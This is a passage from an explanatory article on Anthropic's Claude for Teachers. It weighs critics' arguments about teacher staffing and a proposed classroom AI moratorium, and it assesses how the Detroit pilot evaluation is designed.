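Meijer also objects that AI gives officials a way to spend money without dealing with teachers' working conditions. Straight Arrow cites a Learning Policy Institute estimate that more than 400,000 US teaching positions are vacant or filled by underqualified staff. Creswell would rather pay for more licensed adults in schools, so that teachers have time to write their own plans. She points to Chicago's public schools, which have a budget deficit of more than $700 million.

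Claude for Teachers is free for now, so refusing it wouldn't save a district any license fees to spend on hiring. A district that accepts it still needs someone to review the contract, set up accounts and train staff. Creswell's argument will be much stronger if the product stops being free. Straight Arrow notes that New York City has about 81,000 teachers, so even a modest price per person would add up to millions of dollars.

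Software also can't do what another teacher does. Anthropic itself says that classes may be too large for teachers to meet every student's needs, and a better lesson plan doesn't make a class smaller. A second adult could sit with the students who are stuck while the teacher continues with the rest. If a district can afford either that adult or a paid planning tool, but not both, the evidence so far gives it little reason to choose the tool.

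But most teachers don't face that choice. A teacher with 30 students and no teaching assistant has to plan tomorrow's lesson whether or not the district hires anyone next year, and could reasonably use free help in the meantime. The objection applies better to officials who might treat that help as a substitute for hiring.

Fairplay, a group that campaigns on children and technology, goes further and wants a five-year moratorium on generative AI in classrooms up to twelfth grade. Jean Rogers, who directs its screen-time network, told Straight Arrow that AI has no place there until it is proven safe and effective. Anthropic opposes a moratorium and, according to Straight Arrow, pointed to its work with Detroit's public schools as proof that schools can use AI responsibly. Citing Detroit was premature because no results from the evaluation there had been reported yet.

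### The Detroit evaluation

Anthropic is piloting an evaluation of Claude for Teachers in the Detroit Public Schools Community District this fall. The company said in its August announcement that it will work closely with teachers to study the effect on their wellbeing and practice. Bent said on the podcast that Anthropic wanted to work closely with a few districts, particularly in Title I schools, which receive federal money because many of their students come from low-income families. He said one goal in Detroit is to help teachers shift time back to working with students.

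This is a better goal than saving time in general because researchers can check it. They could record how teachers with Claude spend their planning periods and how often they work with small groups, then compare them with similar teachers without it. If planning time falls but teachers fill the saved time with paperwork, the product will have missed the goal even if they feel less tired.

Anthropic hasn't announced how many teachers are taking part, whether there is a comparison group, who will analyze the data or when the results will appear. Its announcements don't list student learning among the outcomes. A pilot may mainly test the research methods before a larger study. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

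Leaving out test scores is defensible in a first study that lasts a few months, since small effects on learning are hard to detect. But the Turkish trial found its clearest overall effect in students' motivation, which a short survey can measure within a semester. It also found the worst results among students of lower-performing teachers. The Detroit researchers could miss both patterns if they question only the teachers.
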